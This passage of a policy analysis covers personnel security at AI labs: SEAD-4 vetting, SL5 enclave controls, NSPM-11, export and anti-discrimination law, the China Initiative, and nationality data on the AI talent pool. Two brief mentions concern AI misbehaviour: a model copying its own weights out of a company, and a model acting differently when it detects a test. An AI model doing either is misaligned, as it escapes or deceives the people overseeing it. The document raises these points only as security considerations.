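SEAD-4 was designed for US citizens, so a lab would have to rewrite parts of it for anyone else. A Chinese citizen, for example, owes no allegiance to the United States. Using a Chinese passport may suggest a foreign preference in an American, but a Chinese citizen has no other passport. If the lab also kept the government's rule that doubt counts against the applicant, few people with parents in China would pass the top tier. Screening by access level would then have nearly the same result as a ban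 on Chinese citizens, but the process would be slower and more intrusive. Unlike a ban, it might still admit a Chinese citizen whose close family all live in Vancouver.

### What the SL5 draft adds

The SL5 draft focuses less on judging people's character than on what they may do once they have passed vetting. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. Such an attacker could find or groom a candidate with a clean record, so the draft does not rely on vetting alone.

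Two people would have to approve any operation on the weights, at least one of them from the highest of the draft's five sensitivity levels. Only staff at that level could enter the secure network's rooms without an escort, and two of them would always have to be present. Everyone else, including staff at the fourth level, would need an escort from the top level, and the lab would log what they did. Staff from the third level up would accept limits on second jobs, and those at the top would accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The lab would monitor staff more closely at each higher level and could suspend someone's access over warning signs.

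Thiergart and colleagues list screening standards for non-US citizens as an open question. The NIST security catalog they adapt names citizenship and nationality as possible criteria for screening outside developers, but their draft does not make either a condition.

| | Khawam and Schnabel | SL5 draft | SEAD-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of checks depends on | Access to models and weights | Access to protected models and critical infrastructure | Outside its scope |
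| Basis for judging a person | Foreign contacts; factors from SEAD-4 for top roles | Private questionnaire; interviews at the top two levels | 13 guidelines, weighed together |
| Main limits after approval | Logging and continuous vetting | Two-person rule, escorts, monitoring, repeat screening | Outside its scope |
| Foreign nationals | Eligible, but some need export licenses | Standard left open | Written for US citizens |

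A lab could combine these approaches fairly well, using the SL5 levels to sort its jobs and an adapted SEAD-4 to judge the people in the most sensitive ones. For access to model weights, the two-person rule probably adds more security than another interview because it works even when vetting has failed, though two people can collude.

### What NSPM-11 offers companies

A private company cannot search intelligence files, which are the most likely place to find evidence that a foreign service has recruited someone. President Trump offered some help with this on June 5, 2026. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The partnerships are meant to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including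 against distillation.

The partnerships "may include" help with vetting, shared intelligence about threats, joint red-teaming, and technical support like that given to defense contractors. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the effort as voluntary.

The memorandum does not specify which employees the agencies would check, what standard they would use, or whether foreign nationals would qualify. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that agencies could withhold sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation about access. This would protect the government's sources and might ease some of the lab's difficulties with state employment law. But an employee could lose their job over an allegation they never saw. They would also lack the appeal that federal clearance applicants have, because NSPM-11 creates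 no enforceable rights.

The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. As of early December, no agency appears to have announced a vetting arrangement with an AI company. The agencies may still have met the deadline, because they could do so without offering any vetting, and intelligence agencies may prefer not to disclose such arrangements.

The government appeared to be short of people for this work, though. Two days after the deadline, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian agency for helping companies resist hackers, had no visible part in the government's latest AI security project. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* announced a fellowship to place experts in federal offices, citing an "urgent shortage" of staff who understand the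 field. Nevo has proposed a larger national program to reach SL5, with personnel security as a main part.

Companies may also hesitate to accept government help with screening, because an agency would need the names and perhaps the foreign contacts of the people it checked, and some labs distrust what the government might do with that information. According to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026), Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that its positions on AI policy could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". The government already has those employees' visa files, but it may not know which of them work on the model weights or have family trouble at home.

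### Proposals to limit people by nationality

Before June, officials floated the idea of barring foreign employees from frontier models, but the administration never published it. The nearest thing to a public platform comes from Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger guardrails on AI. In October 2026 it released an "America First AI Policy" that includes export controls and visa restrictions, according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026).

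Visa restrictions take effect much earlier than vetting does. They can keep a researcher from joining a US lab, even to work on published papers, but they do not affect a spy who already has a green card. If the group's restrictions covered AI researchers, they would also shrink the pool safety teams recruit from, even though the group wants AI to be safer.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how many people a visa rule would affect. The government approved 219 people for H-1B visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to Rahman. That figure leaves out employees on other visas and those who already had green cards, and some of the 219 have probably left or become permanent residents. Anthropic told investors that immigration policies which "restrain the flow of professional and technical talent" could make it harder to recruit and keep staff.

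The clearest parallel in Congress concerns the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, which do open science as well as weapons research. *Senate Hearing 119-45* records a 2025 session of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee on the security risks from nationals of "countries of risk" who work there. Senator Tom Cotton's GATE Act would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the laboratories unless the energy secretary granted a waiver.

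A country list excludes far fewer people than a ban on all foreign nationals. Applied to AI companies, it would not affect Canadian or British researchers. For nationals of listed countries, the policy could range from a ban to individual vetting, depending on how often officials granted the waiver.

The three main proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI deal mostly with models rather than staff. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The SAFE AI draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. If these evaluators were ordinary federal employees, they would generally have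 to be US citizens, like CAISSI's staff. A lab's Chinese or British testers might then work beside government evaluators but be ineligible for those jobs.

### A Chinese researcher who needs the weights

Suppose a Chinese citizen with an H-1B visa and parents in Shanghai does interpretability research at an American lab. Most safety staff can do their work by typing questions into a model, but this researcher's code has to run directly on the weights. The code records the numbers inside the model while the model processes a sentence, and changes some of them to see how the answer changes. This might reveal, for example, whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

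| Rule | Likely result | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Current export law | No license needed | An is-informed letter from BIS |
| Ban on foreign persons | No access | A green card |
| Ban on Chinese citizens | No access | Another citizenship |
| Top-tier vetting with SEAD-4 factors | Probably no access | Parents leaving China, or a more lenient standard |
| SL5-style enclave | Approved code can run on the weights | Cause for concern during screening or monitoring |

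A ban on foreign persons would keep the researcher out for years, because people born in China usually face a long wait for an employment-based green card. Under top-tier vetting, a cautious reviewer would have good reason to refuse the researcher because of the parents in Shanghai. Vetting by access and exclusion by nationality may well have the same result in this case.

The lab can avoid that choice by changing what the researcher can do in the job. In the weight enclaves that Thiergart and colleagues propose, nobody may write and run code interactively. The researcher could develop an experiment on an open-weight model, then submit the code to be tested and digitally signed before it ran on the protected one. The results would come out over a connection physically too slow to carry the weights away. The draft does not set a speed, but at ten kilobytes a second, copying a terabyte of weights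 would take more than three years.

Someone who works this way can use the weights but cannot take them, so they arguably belong in Khawam and Schnabel's middle tier. The same barriers would also hinder an American thief or a model that tried to copy itself out of the company, neither of which a nationality rule would stop.

These controls would slow research. Interpretability researchers often work by running a quick experiment, looking at the result and trying another. If every script had to wait a day for approval, an afternoon's work could take weeks. The reviewers would also need to understand the code well, since a script that reads a model's internal numbers might be written to leak them. The slow connection protects the weights but not ideas, because a description of a new training method fits in a short email. Without the top sensitivity level, the researcher would need an escort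 to enter the secure rooms.

Few labs could set this up quickly. The task force aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and the kinds of facilities and chips it describes take years to plan. In the meantime, a lab could let the researcher study smaller or older models freely and run experiments on the newest one through a colleague, with a second person approving any large transfer of data. The colleague should need this approval too, even if they are American, because anyone able to copy the weights without a second person's involvement could sell them.

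## Employment law: the General Motors and SpaceX cases

Export law may require an AI company to keep someone away from controlled technology even when discrimination law forbids the company to refuse that person a job. The two laws conflict less often than many employers think, because almost everyone whom US law protects against citizenship discrimination can see controlled technology without a license. General Motors and SpaceX got into trouble over their treatment of green-card holders, refugees and people granted asylum (asylees), who were US persons under export law.

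### Whom the citizenship rule protects

In 1986, Congress banned discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing, in the same law that created penalties for employing people without permission to work. According to Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch*, the ban reflected concern for both American workers and immigrants with permission to work. The U.S. Code's *§ 1324b* (2020) applies the ban to employers with at least four employees and lists the people it protects.

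| Applicant | Does the citizenship rule protect them? | Do they need a license to see controlled technology? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Yes | No |
| Refugee or asylee | Yes | No |
| Recent green-card holder | Yes | No |
| Green-card holder who put off applying for citizenship | No | No |
| H-1B or student visa holder | No | Depends on the technology and their country |

The middle column nearly matches the right-hand column because the export regulations define a US person partly by reference to section 1324b. Refugees and asylees can live and work in the United States indefinitely, whereas an H-1B worker's permission to do so depends on an employer's petition. The government also vets refugees before admitting them and asylees before granting them asylum, as the Justice Department pointed out when it sued SpaceX.

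Green-card holders lose their protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, usually after five years of permanent residence. A Chinese researcher who wants to keep Chinese citizenship may let that deadline pass. An employer could then reject the researcher for not being a US citizen without breaking section 1324b, even though export law would still treat the researcher as a US person.

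An employer may discriminate by citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or where the attorney general finds it essential for doing business with the government. A lab with a classified contract can therefore require citizenship for the cleared jobs. A general fear of espionage does not justify a citizenship requirement. An employer may also prefer a citizen to an equally qualified non-citizen, but this does not allow it to refuse to consider non-citizens at all.

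The statute sets fines of $250 to $2,000 per victim for a first offense, before adjustment for inflation. An administrative judge can also order the employer to hire rejected applicants and give them back pay. The rule also protects Americans. Facebook settled with the Justice and Labor Departments for about $14 million over claims that it had favored visa holders for some jobs.

### National origin and Title VII

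Work-visa holders have more protection under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers with 15 or more employees to discriminate by national origin (roughly, the country a person or their ancestors came from). In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that refusing to hire non-citizens does not in itself violate Title VII, though it can if the purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. A lab that turned away all visa holders would therefore have a reasonable defense. The defense would be weaker for a lab that accepted Canadians and Indians on visas but refused Chinese citizens. A lab would probably be breaking the law if it vetted Chinese-born Americans more harshly than other Americans because of their birthplace.

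Title VII has a narrow national-security exception. It applies only if the government has restricted the job for national-security reasons, under a program based on a statute or executive order, and the applicant has not met the requirement. The usual example is a security clearance. If a job requires one and the government refuses to grant it, the employer can reject the candidate. Courts have rarely reviewed such refusals since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

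The exception probably does not cover a lab's private vetting, such as the questionnaires and interviews in the draft SL5 standard, because no government program requires such vetting. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that offers companies help with vetting, is unlikely to change this while participation remains voluntary.

Visa holders may also be able to use Section 1981, a nineteenth-century civil-rights law that gives everyone in the country the same right to make contracts that white citizens have. Some federal courts have read it as barring private employers from discriminating against non-citizens. At least one appeals court has rejected that reading, so whether the law helps a visa holder depends on where the employer is.

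### General Motors and the unnecessary passport

The Justice Department's Immigrant and Employee Rights Section, which enforces section 1324b, began investigating General Motors (GM) in July 2020. GM had export-controlled technology, so it needed to know which new employees were foreign persons. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, GM required green-card holders to produce an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment.

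GM also combined this export check with Form I-9, which US employers use to confirm that a new hire may work in the country. The law lets workers choose which documents to show. The Justice Department concluded that combining the checks led GM to demand specific and unnecessary documents from non-citizens.

GM was right that export law gave it a reason to ask about immigration status. But a green card already proves that someone is a US person, whatever other nationality they hold. The passport rule was an obstacle for anyone whose passport had expired, especially if they had reason to avoid their home government's consulate.

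GM denied breaking the law, and no judge ruled on the claims. In April 2023 it agreed to pay $365,000, stop asking for the passports and separate the two checks. It had to put different employees in charge of each check, store the documents separately and send the department its I-9 data every six months. The two-year agreement ended in April 2025.

### SpaceX and the green-card rule

The Justice Department's accusations against SpaceX were more serious because they involved refusing people jobs. In August 2023 it alleged that the company had discriminated against refugees and asylees from September 2018 to May 2022. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had written on Twitter in 2020 that US law required "at least a green card" to work at SpaceX. According to the department's *Complaint*, the company made similar claims in at least 14 job advertisements and other online postings.

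The complaint also cites SpaceX's hiring records. Recruiters used the code "not authorized to work/ITAR ineligible" to reject asylees, including one with more than nine years of relevant engineering experience. SpaceX hired more than 10,000 people in this period, but only one had identified as an asylee on the application, and none as a refugee. It hired that person about four months after learning of the investigation.

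SpaceX denied discriminating. It argued that export law strictly limited whom it could employ and that it had hired hundreds of non-citizens, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp v. Bell*. The second argument is weak because those employees could all have been green-card holders.

The government made two arguments about export law. First, refugees and asylees are US persons, so SpaceX could show them controlled technology without a license. Second, even for foreign persons, the export rules limit only what an employee may see, not whom a company may hire. The first argument seems conclusive because it follows from the regulations' definition of a US person. The second matters more to an AI lab, where a foreign employee can often do useful work without seeing controlled technology.

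No judge decided whether SpaceX had discriminated. The company challenged the proceedings in a federal court in Texas, and in November 2023 Judge Rolando Olvera halted them. He found that the administrative judges who hear these cases probably exercised more power than the Constitution allowed, given how they were appointed. The Justice Department had tried to fix the problem a month earlier with a rule letting the attorney general review their decisions.

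In February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office, the department dropped the case. The *Order Confirming Dismissal* (2025) from OCAHO, the office that hears such complaints, records that the dismissal was "with prejudice", which prevents the department from bringing the same claims again. The Texas court closed SpaceX's own suit as moot in March.

Axios' *DOJ moves to drop discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX* (2025) noted that the case could be among the first against a Musk company to be formally dropped under Trump. Musk was then working for the administration, so favoritism is an obvious suspicion, but Olvera's ruling also gave the department a legal reason to drop the case. Either way, the dismissal does not support SpaceX's reading of export law.

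### Does the government's guidance still stand?

The Justice Department published *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* alongside the GM settlement and revised it in March 2024. The fact sheet advises employers not to tell applicants that export rules require a particular citizenship or immigration status, and not to use those rules as a reason to limit jobs. It also advises them to check export status only for jobs that involve controlled items and to tell workers the reason for the check.

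It is unclear how firmly the department still supports this advice. It has marked its press releases on GM and SpaceX as archived material that may be outdated, and it dropped the SpaceX case, the larger of the two. But archiving the press releases did not withdraw the fact sheet, which was never binding. Employers' duties come from section 1324b, which only Congress can repeal. A rejected applicant who alleges deliberate discrimination must file a charge with the department within 180 days of the alleged discrimination. If the department declines to act, the applicant can take the case to an administrative judge.

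### California's law on background reports

Even a lab that considers every applicant fairly may have trouble vetting them. Most leading US labs are headquartered in California, where the California Civil Code's *Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act* (ICRAA) governs background reports that an employer buys from an outside firm. The law dates from 1975 (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, 2019). It covers reports on a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, which would normally include a report on the person's foreign contacts. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) explains that California's law covers information from any source, while the federal equivalent covers only information from interviews.

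California Civil Code section 1786.16 requires the employer to tell the candidate in a separate document who will investigate and what they will look into, and to get written consent. If the candidate asks for a copy of the report, the employer must send one within three business days of receiving the report. These duties do not apply when an employer already suspects the person of misconduct.

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group to counter economic espionage, wants Congress to override the law. In his *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (Lyons, 2026), he argued that it effectively prevents foreign-influence checks because an employer should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. If the candidate is working for a foreign service, that service could learn from the report what the investigators found and missed. The outside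 firm can usually withhold its sources, but a candidate who sues may be able to get them through the court.

A violation costs at least $10,000 per person outside class actions, plus legal fees. A California appeals court has ruled that people can sue without proving actual harm, according to Duane Morris' *No Actual Harm Required* (2026). That case involved tenants, but the same damages provision covers job applicants. If a lab used a defective consent form for 500 candidates and each sued separately, it could owe $5 million.

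Another legal obstacle, which Lyons does not mention, is that outside background-check firms generally may not report adverse information more than seven years old unless a regulator explicitly requires the employer to check for it. A report might therefore leave out a candidate's membership in a Chinese talent program eight years ago, which a government clearance investigation would normally cover.

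The argument for keeping the law is that background reports are sometimes wrong. Many Chinese people share a few common surnames, and different names can be spelled the same in English, so an investigator could easily attribute one researcher's military affiliation to another. ICRAA lets people dispute an error and requires the outside firm to investigate, normally within 30 days. If an acquaintance says something damaging, the firm must try to confirm it with another source, unless that acquaintance is the best possible source. Without a copy of the report, a candidate might never learn why several labs had rejected them.

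Lyons also overstates how much the law prevents. The law largely exempts checks that an employer carries out itself, although the employer must still give candidates copies of certain public records, such as convictions and lawsuits. Anthropic and OpenAI have hired counterintelligence staff, who could do much of this checking. A small nonprofit that tests models probably could not do the same, so the law burdens such organizations more.

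Just Security suggests overriding only particular procedures, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. This is more reasonable than a general exemption for technology companies. For the few people who can move model weights, Congress could let labs withhold the most sensitive findings but require them to give candidates a summary and a chance to correct mistakes. Title VII would still apply, so a lab could not use the exemption to investigate only people with Chinese names.

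### Three job advertisements

A private lab in San Francisco wants to hire someone to test whether its models could help make chemical weapons, and it is considering three ways to word the job advertisement.

Restricting the job to "US citizens only" would almost certainly violate section 1324b. It would exclude a recent green-card holder and an asylee, both of whom could read every transcript without an export license. The lab could impose this restriction if a government contract required a clearance for the job. NIST can impose it at the government's AI testing center because the federal civil service has a citizenship rule.

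"US persons only" is much safer, provided the lab explains that the term includes green-card holders, refugees and asylees. OpenAI included this explanation in its advertisement for a biological-risk researcher. Without it, many applicants would assume that "US person" meant "citizen", and in its complaint against SpaceX the government treated discouraging protected people from applying as discrimination in itself.

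The wording still conflicts with the Justice Department's advice if the lab cites export law as the reason. *Anti-Discrimination Concerns in Light of U.S. Export Control Compliance Requirements*, a law firm's article on JD Supra, reports that the department considers a US-person-only hiring policy overly broad. The department seems to go further than the statute here, since the visa holders the advertisement excludes have no citizenship-discrimination claim under section 1324b. They might still sue under Section 1981, or under Title VII if the policy was a cover for excluding people of a particular national origin. The lab would also find it harder to justify the restriction for its recruiters and accountants than for this tester.

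"Must be able to obtain an export license" sounds the most welcoming but is badly worded, because US persons do not need a license and the employer, not the worker, applies for one. A citizen or refugee might wrongly conclude that they are ineligible. The lab could instead write that it welcomes all applicants with permission to work and will seek an export license if the job requires one.

With that wording, a Canadian on a work visa would have a realistic chance. The lab would have to consider a Chinese citizen too, but could explain that the State Department would probably refuse a license to share weapons data covered by the arms rules. Someone born in China who is now only a Canadian citizen is a harder case, because the arms rules also count former citizenships. Rejecting this person for that reason would come close to discriminating by national origin. The lab could argue that Title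 VII's national-security exception applies, since the government imposes the license requirement, but that argument seems untested for AI evaluators.

The lab may also have to wait for the license. Another law firm, writing on JD Supra, interprets the department's 2023 guidance to mean that employers should allow reasonable time to get one, though the 2024 fact sheet does not include that advice. If the lab needs test results within three weeks, it could still hire the Canadian and withhold the restricted transcripts from them until the license arrives.

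## The China Initiative and the size of the talent pool

From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a program to find and prosecute people who stole secrets for China. Although it did not bar anyone from a job, it is the best-studied recent example of a government treating ties to one country as a sign of risk, and the studies give some idea of what an AI lab might lose under a nationality rule. The effect of such a rule would also depend on how many of the people a lab wants to hire are foreign, and on how much harm each of them could do.

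### How the cases ended

The China Initiative's stated target was economic espionage. But according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), prosecutors mostly pursued university scientists of Chinese origin, often for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions when they applied for federal grants. The government openly investigated about 150 academics and charged two dozen.

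Many of these cases depended on whether someone had lied on a form or misunderstood it. Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, in January 2021. His lab closed and his research group dispersed, and a year later prosecutors dropped all the charges. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after concluding that the rules had confused him and that he had made no definite attempt to deceive the government. Times Higher Education's *Ethnic Chinese scientists fear heavy US surveillance* reports that the university agreed to rehire Hu, a naturalised Canadian, but that he was still seeking back pay and help restoring the visa he lost after his arrest.

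The program did catch at least one professional spy. In November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. He had approached one of its engineers through an invitation to lecture at a Chinese university. Cases like this are the best defense of the program, and they came from industry, which had valuable secrets to steal.

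There was also a reasonable case for checking academics' disclosures. Even if nobody is spying, a funder needs to know whether an applicant already has a laboratory abroad doing the same work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began its own inquiries in 2018. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that by July 2021 these had involved at least 214 scientists, and that about 90 percent of the cases concerned support from China or activities there. In 2024 the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, described the government's actions as protection against "concerning activities" by China, but acknowledged that they had created a difficult climate for Asian researchers (*Pandora's Box*).

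Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general who ended the China Initiative, said genuine security concerns had driven the cases, but grouping them under one country's name had created a harmful perception of bias. The Justice Department replaced the initiative with a broader strategy against hostile states. *The China Initiative must end*, an editorial published that week, noted that officials were not winding down any of about 2,000 open cases.

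### Fear, departures and lost output

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022, for a group that formed in response to Chen's arrest. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Of the people avoiding grants, 84 percent said they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form.

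These figures probably overstate the program's effect. The sample was not random, and frightened people had more reason to answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this bias and a second one, toward answers that respondents thought the surveyors wanted. Respondents also feared things other than the program. Asked why they felt unsafe, 67 percent cited government investigations and 65 percent cited anti-Asian violence.

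A survey by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans, drew 1,949 responses in summer 2021 from scientists of Chinese and other descent, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Study Finds Racial Profiling of Scientists of Chinese Descent*. About 51 percent of the scientists of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance, compared with about 12 percent of the others. General unease during the pandemic cannot easily explain a gap that large.

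Far fewer researchers left than considered leaving. Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on scientific papers to track researchers who moved from the United States to China. The South China Morning Post put the number at 1,400 or more. By 2018, when the China Initiative began, returns were already roughly three to five times their 2005–2010 level, depending on field and seniority. By 2021, they were five to six times the 2005–2010 level, except in the life sciences. The program may have sped up the trend, but China's heavy spending on science had been drawing people back for years.

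Jia and colleagues studied whether the NIH inquiries, rather than the prosecutions, affected scientists' output. They compared 35,140 US life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with people in other foreign countries. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other, which cancels out anything that affects both groups equally. For example, citations fell for both groups after 2018 because newer papers have had less time to attract them, but they fell further for the scientists with Chinese collaborators.

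Jia and colleagues adjusted for each scientist's earlier record and estimated that scientists with Chinese collaborators published about 2 percent fewer papers than they otherwise would have, and that citations to their work fell by about 10 percent. The pandemic may explain some of this, since it disrupted work with China in particular, but the gap had already opened in 2019. Citations could have fallen because the research got worse or because other scientists became less willing to cite it, and the study cannot separate the two.

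The decline was no larger at universities with publicly known investigations than at others, which suggests that the worry spread well beyond the people under suspicion. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, and some had relied on those projects for equipment or for recruiting students. Fields that suffered more in the United States also grew more slowly in China, so the scrutiny may have hurt research in both countries.

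### Would company researchers react the same way?

The 10 percent estimate does not apply to an AI company. It comes largely from life scientists who depended on federal grants and Chinese collaborators, and an engineer at OpenAI may have neither. A company lab also has secrets worth stealing, whereas many of the academics meant to publish their research. The theft at Google is more like the China Initiative's industrial cases than Chen's case.

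The fear of making a mistake on a form might carry over to AI labs. A lab that adopts a clearance-style questionnaire would ask its staff to list their foreign contacts, and people with large families in China would have the most chances to leave something out. A lab could reduce this fear by letting employees correct honest omissions without penalty.

There is little direct evidence about why Chinese researchers leave AI companies. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who worked on Anthropic's Claude models for about a year, explained on his personal website why he left for Google DeepMind in September 2025. He attributed about 40 percent of his decision to disagreement with what he considered anti-China statements by Anthropic, which had called China an adversarial nation. He thought most of his colleagues would disagree with those statements too. Most of his decision concerned internal matters that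 he did not disclose. (He is not the Yao Shunyu who left OpenAI at around the same time.)

No rule excluded Yao, and he went to another Western lab, so the United States did not lose him. His case shows only that what a company says publicly about a country can matter to employees from that country. A formal bar would presumably matter more, including to people whose jobs it did not affect.

### How many leading researchers are foreign?

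The 70 percent figure that Just Security cites for foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a July 2023 report by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The report covers 217 people who ranked among the top US-based authors between 2010 and 2021 by papers, citations or a measure that combines the two. At least 152 were born or educated abroad, including 50 from China. Most were late in their careers or retired, and about three-quarters had worked mainly at universities, so they are a poor guide to the young engineers who staff AI companies today.

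Other studies count authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and treat the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the share of its sample with first degrees from China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2022. WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* (2024) reports that among those working in the United States in 2022, 38 percent had first degrees from China and 37 percent had first degrees from the United States.

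Just Security attributes two newer but unreliable figures to MacroPolo: 38 percent of researchers at recent conferences took their first degree in China, and 72 percent of China-educated researchers now work in the United States. The figures match a "Version 3.0" of the tracker on an archive site carrying MacroPolo's name, but MacroPolo had closed and had announced that it would publish no new work there. "Version 3.0" also lists the share of top China-educated researchers still working in China as 11 percent, although the share is above half in every recent count from an identifiable source. In the genuine 2019 data, 11 percent was the share of all sampled researchers, of any origin, who worked in China, so whoever wrote the page seems to have mixed up old numbers.

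*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in September 2026, is the successor to MacroPolo's work and covers more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference. It found that 57 percent had Chinese first degrees. Of all the authors, 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States, a reversal since 2022. The Economist had earlier analyzed a sample of almost 4,000 authors from the same conference, and separately looked up the people OpenAI credited for its GPT-5 model.

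| Source | People counted | Origins of those in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | 217 leading authors, 2010–2021 | 70% foreign-born or foreign-educated; 23% from China |
| MacroPolo | NeurIPS authors, 2022 | 38% with a Chinese first degree |
| The Economist | NeurIPS authors, 2025 | About 35% with a Chinese first degree |
| Carnegie Endowment | NeurIPS authors, 2025 | Chinese share 4 points higher than in 2022, so roughly 42% |
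| The Economist | 483 GPT-5 contributors | 15% with at least one Chinese degree |

The two 2025 estimates differ by about seven points, perhaps because of sampling. The GPT-5 figure is much lower, partly because the list included marketing, design and leadership staff. The NeurIPS data may also overstate the Chinese share of American AI talent as a whole, because many of the best people at American companies no longer publish. But Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* points out that counting first degrees misses people who grew up in China and went to an American university, such as Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora.

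None of these studies records citizenship, which is their biggest gap when it comes to hiring rules. They also do not separate safety researchers from the rest of the field, and the fellowships that train many newcomers to safety research do not appear to publish their cohorts by citizenship. Any estimate of the share of safety researchers who would fail a citizenship requirement is therefore a guess.

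### Whether they stay

Most Chinese AI researchers who build careers in the United States stay there. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 who were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. An older CSET study found that 91 percent of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years after graduating.

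The few who leave can matter a great deal. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. The people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample were already established before the China Initiative had run for long, and some probably had green cards, so the sample cannot show how a student deciding today would choose.

The supply of new researchers from China is the weaker point. The share of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors who work in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which attributes the rise to China's booming AI industry and tighter US visa rules. The Economist also found more researchers returning, with 28 percent of Chinese authors who had earned graduate degrees abroad working in China in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2019. Even so, the Chinese-educated share of researchers in the United States has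 fallen little, if at all, because China now produces so many more researchers.

### One thousand candidates

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose 1,000 new graduates of US doctoral programs are qualified for a safety role and resemble everyone who earned a US science or engineering doctorate in 2020. Xie and colleagues report that 46 percent of those 2020 graduates held temporary visas, and that 17 percent of all the graduates were visa holders from China. That makes 460 visa holders, 170 of them Chinese. Assume that 500 of the others are citizens and 40 have green cards, and that ten of the green-card holders are Chinese.

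AI probably has a larger foreign share than science as a whole, so the table includes a second, invented group with 600 visa holders (300 of them Chinese), 360 citizens and the same 40 green-card holders. The assumed pass rates for the five-year residence rule are 95 percent for citizens, 100 percent for green-card holders and 75 percent for visa holders. For the ten-year rule, they are 90, 50 and 10 percent.

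| Rule | Still eligible, 2020 mix | Still eligible, more foreign mix |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Five years' residence | 860 | 832 |
| Bar on Chinese citizens | 820 | 690 |
| US persons only | 540 | 400 |
| Ten years' residence | 516 | 404 |
| US citizens only | 500 | 360 |

A residence rule can be among the mildest or the harshest restrictions, depending on its length. A five-year rule excludes few people who did a doctorate in the country, because the degree takes about that long. A ten-year rule excludes roughly as many as a US-persons rule does. The British institute's two-year minimum for mid-level clearance would exclude almost nobody in this group.

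Accepting green-card holders adds only 40 people at first, but the number grows as visa holders become permanent residents. How quickly they do so depends on where they were born. In 2022 CSET put the wait in one common green-card category at about four years for Chinese applicants and at least 11 years for Indian applicants. A US-persons rule may therefore keep out an Indian researcher for much longer than a Chinese one, although US officials worry far more about China.

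A bar on Chinese citizens leaves a large pool, but it excludes 180 people in the first group and 310 in the second. Few of them would have left the country anyway. At the 87 percent stay rate that Xie and colleagues give for Chinese graduates, about 148 of the 170 on visas would remain in the United States, and many of them would be available to other employers.

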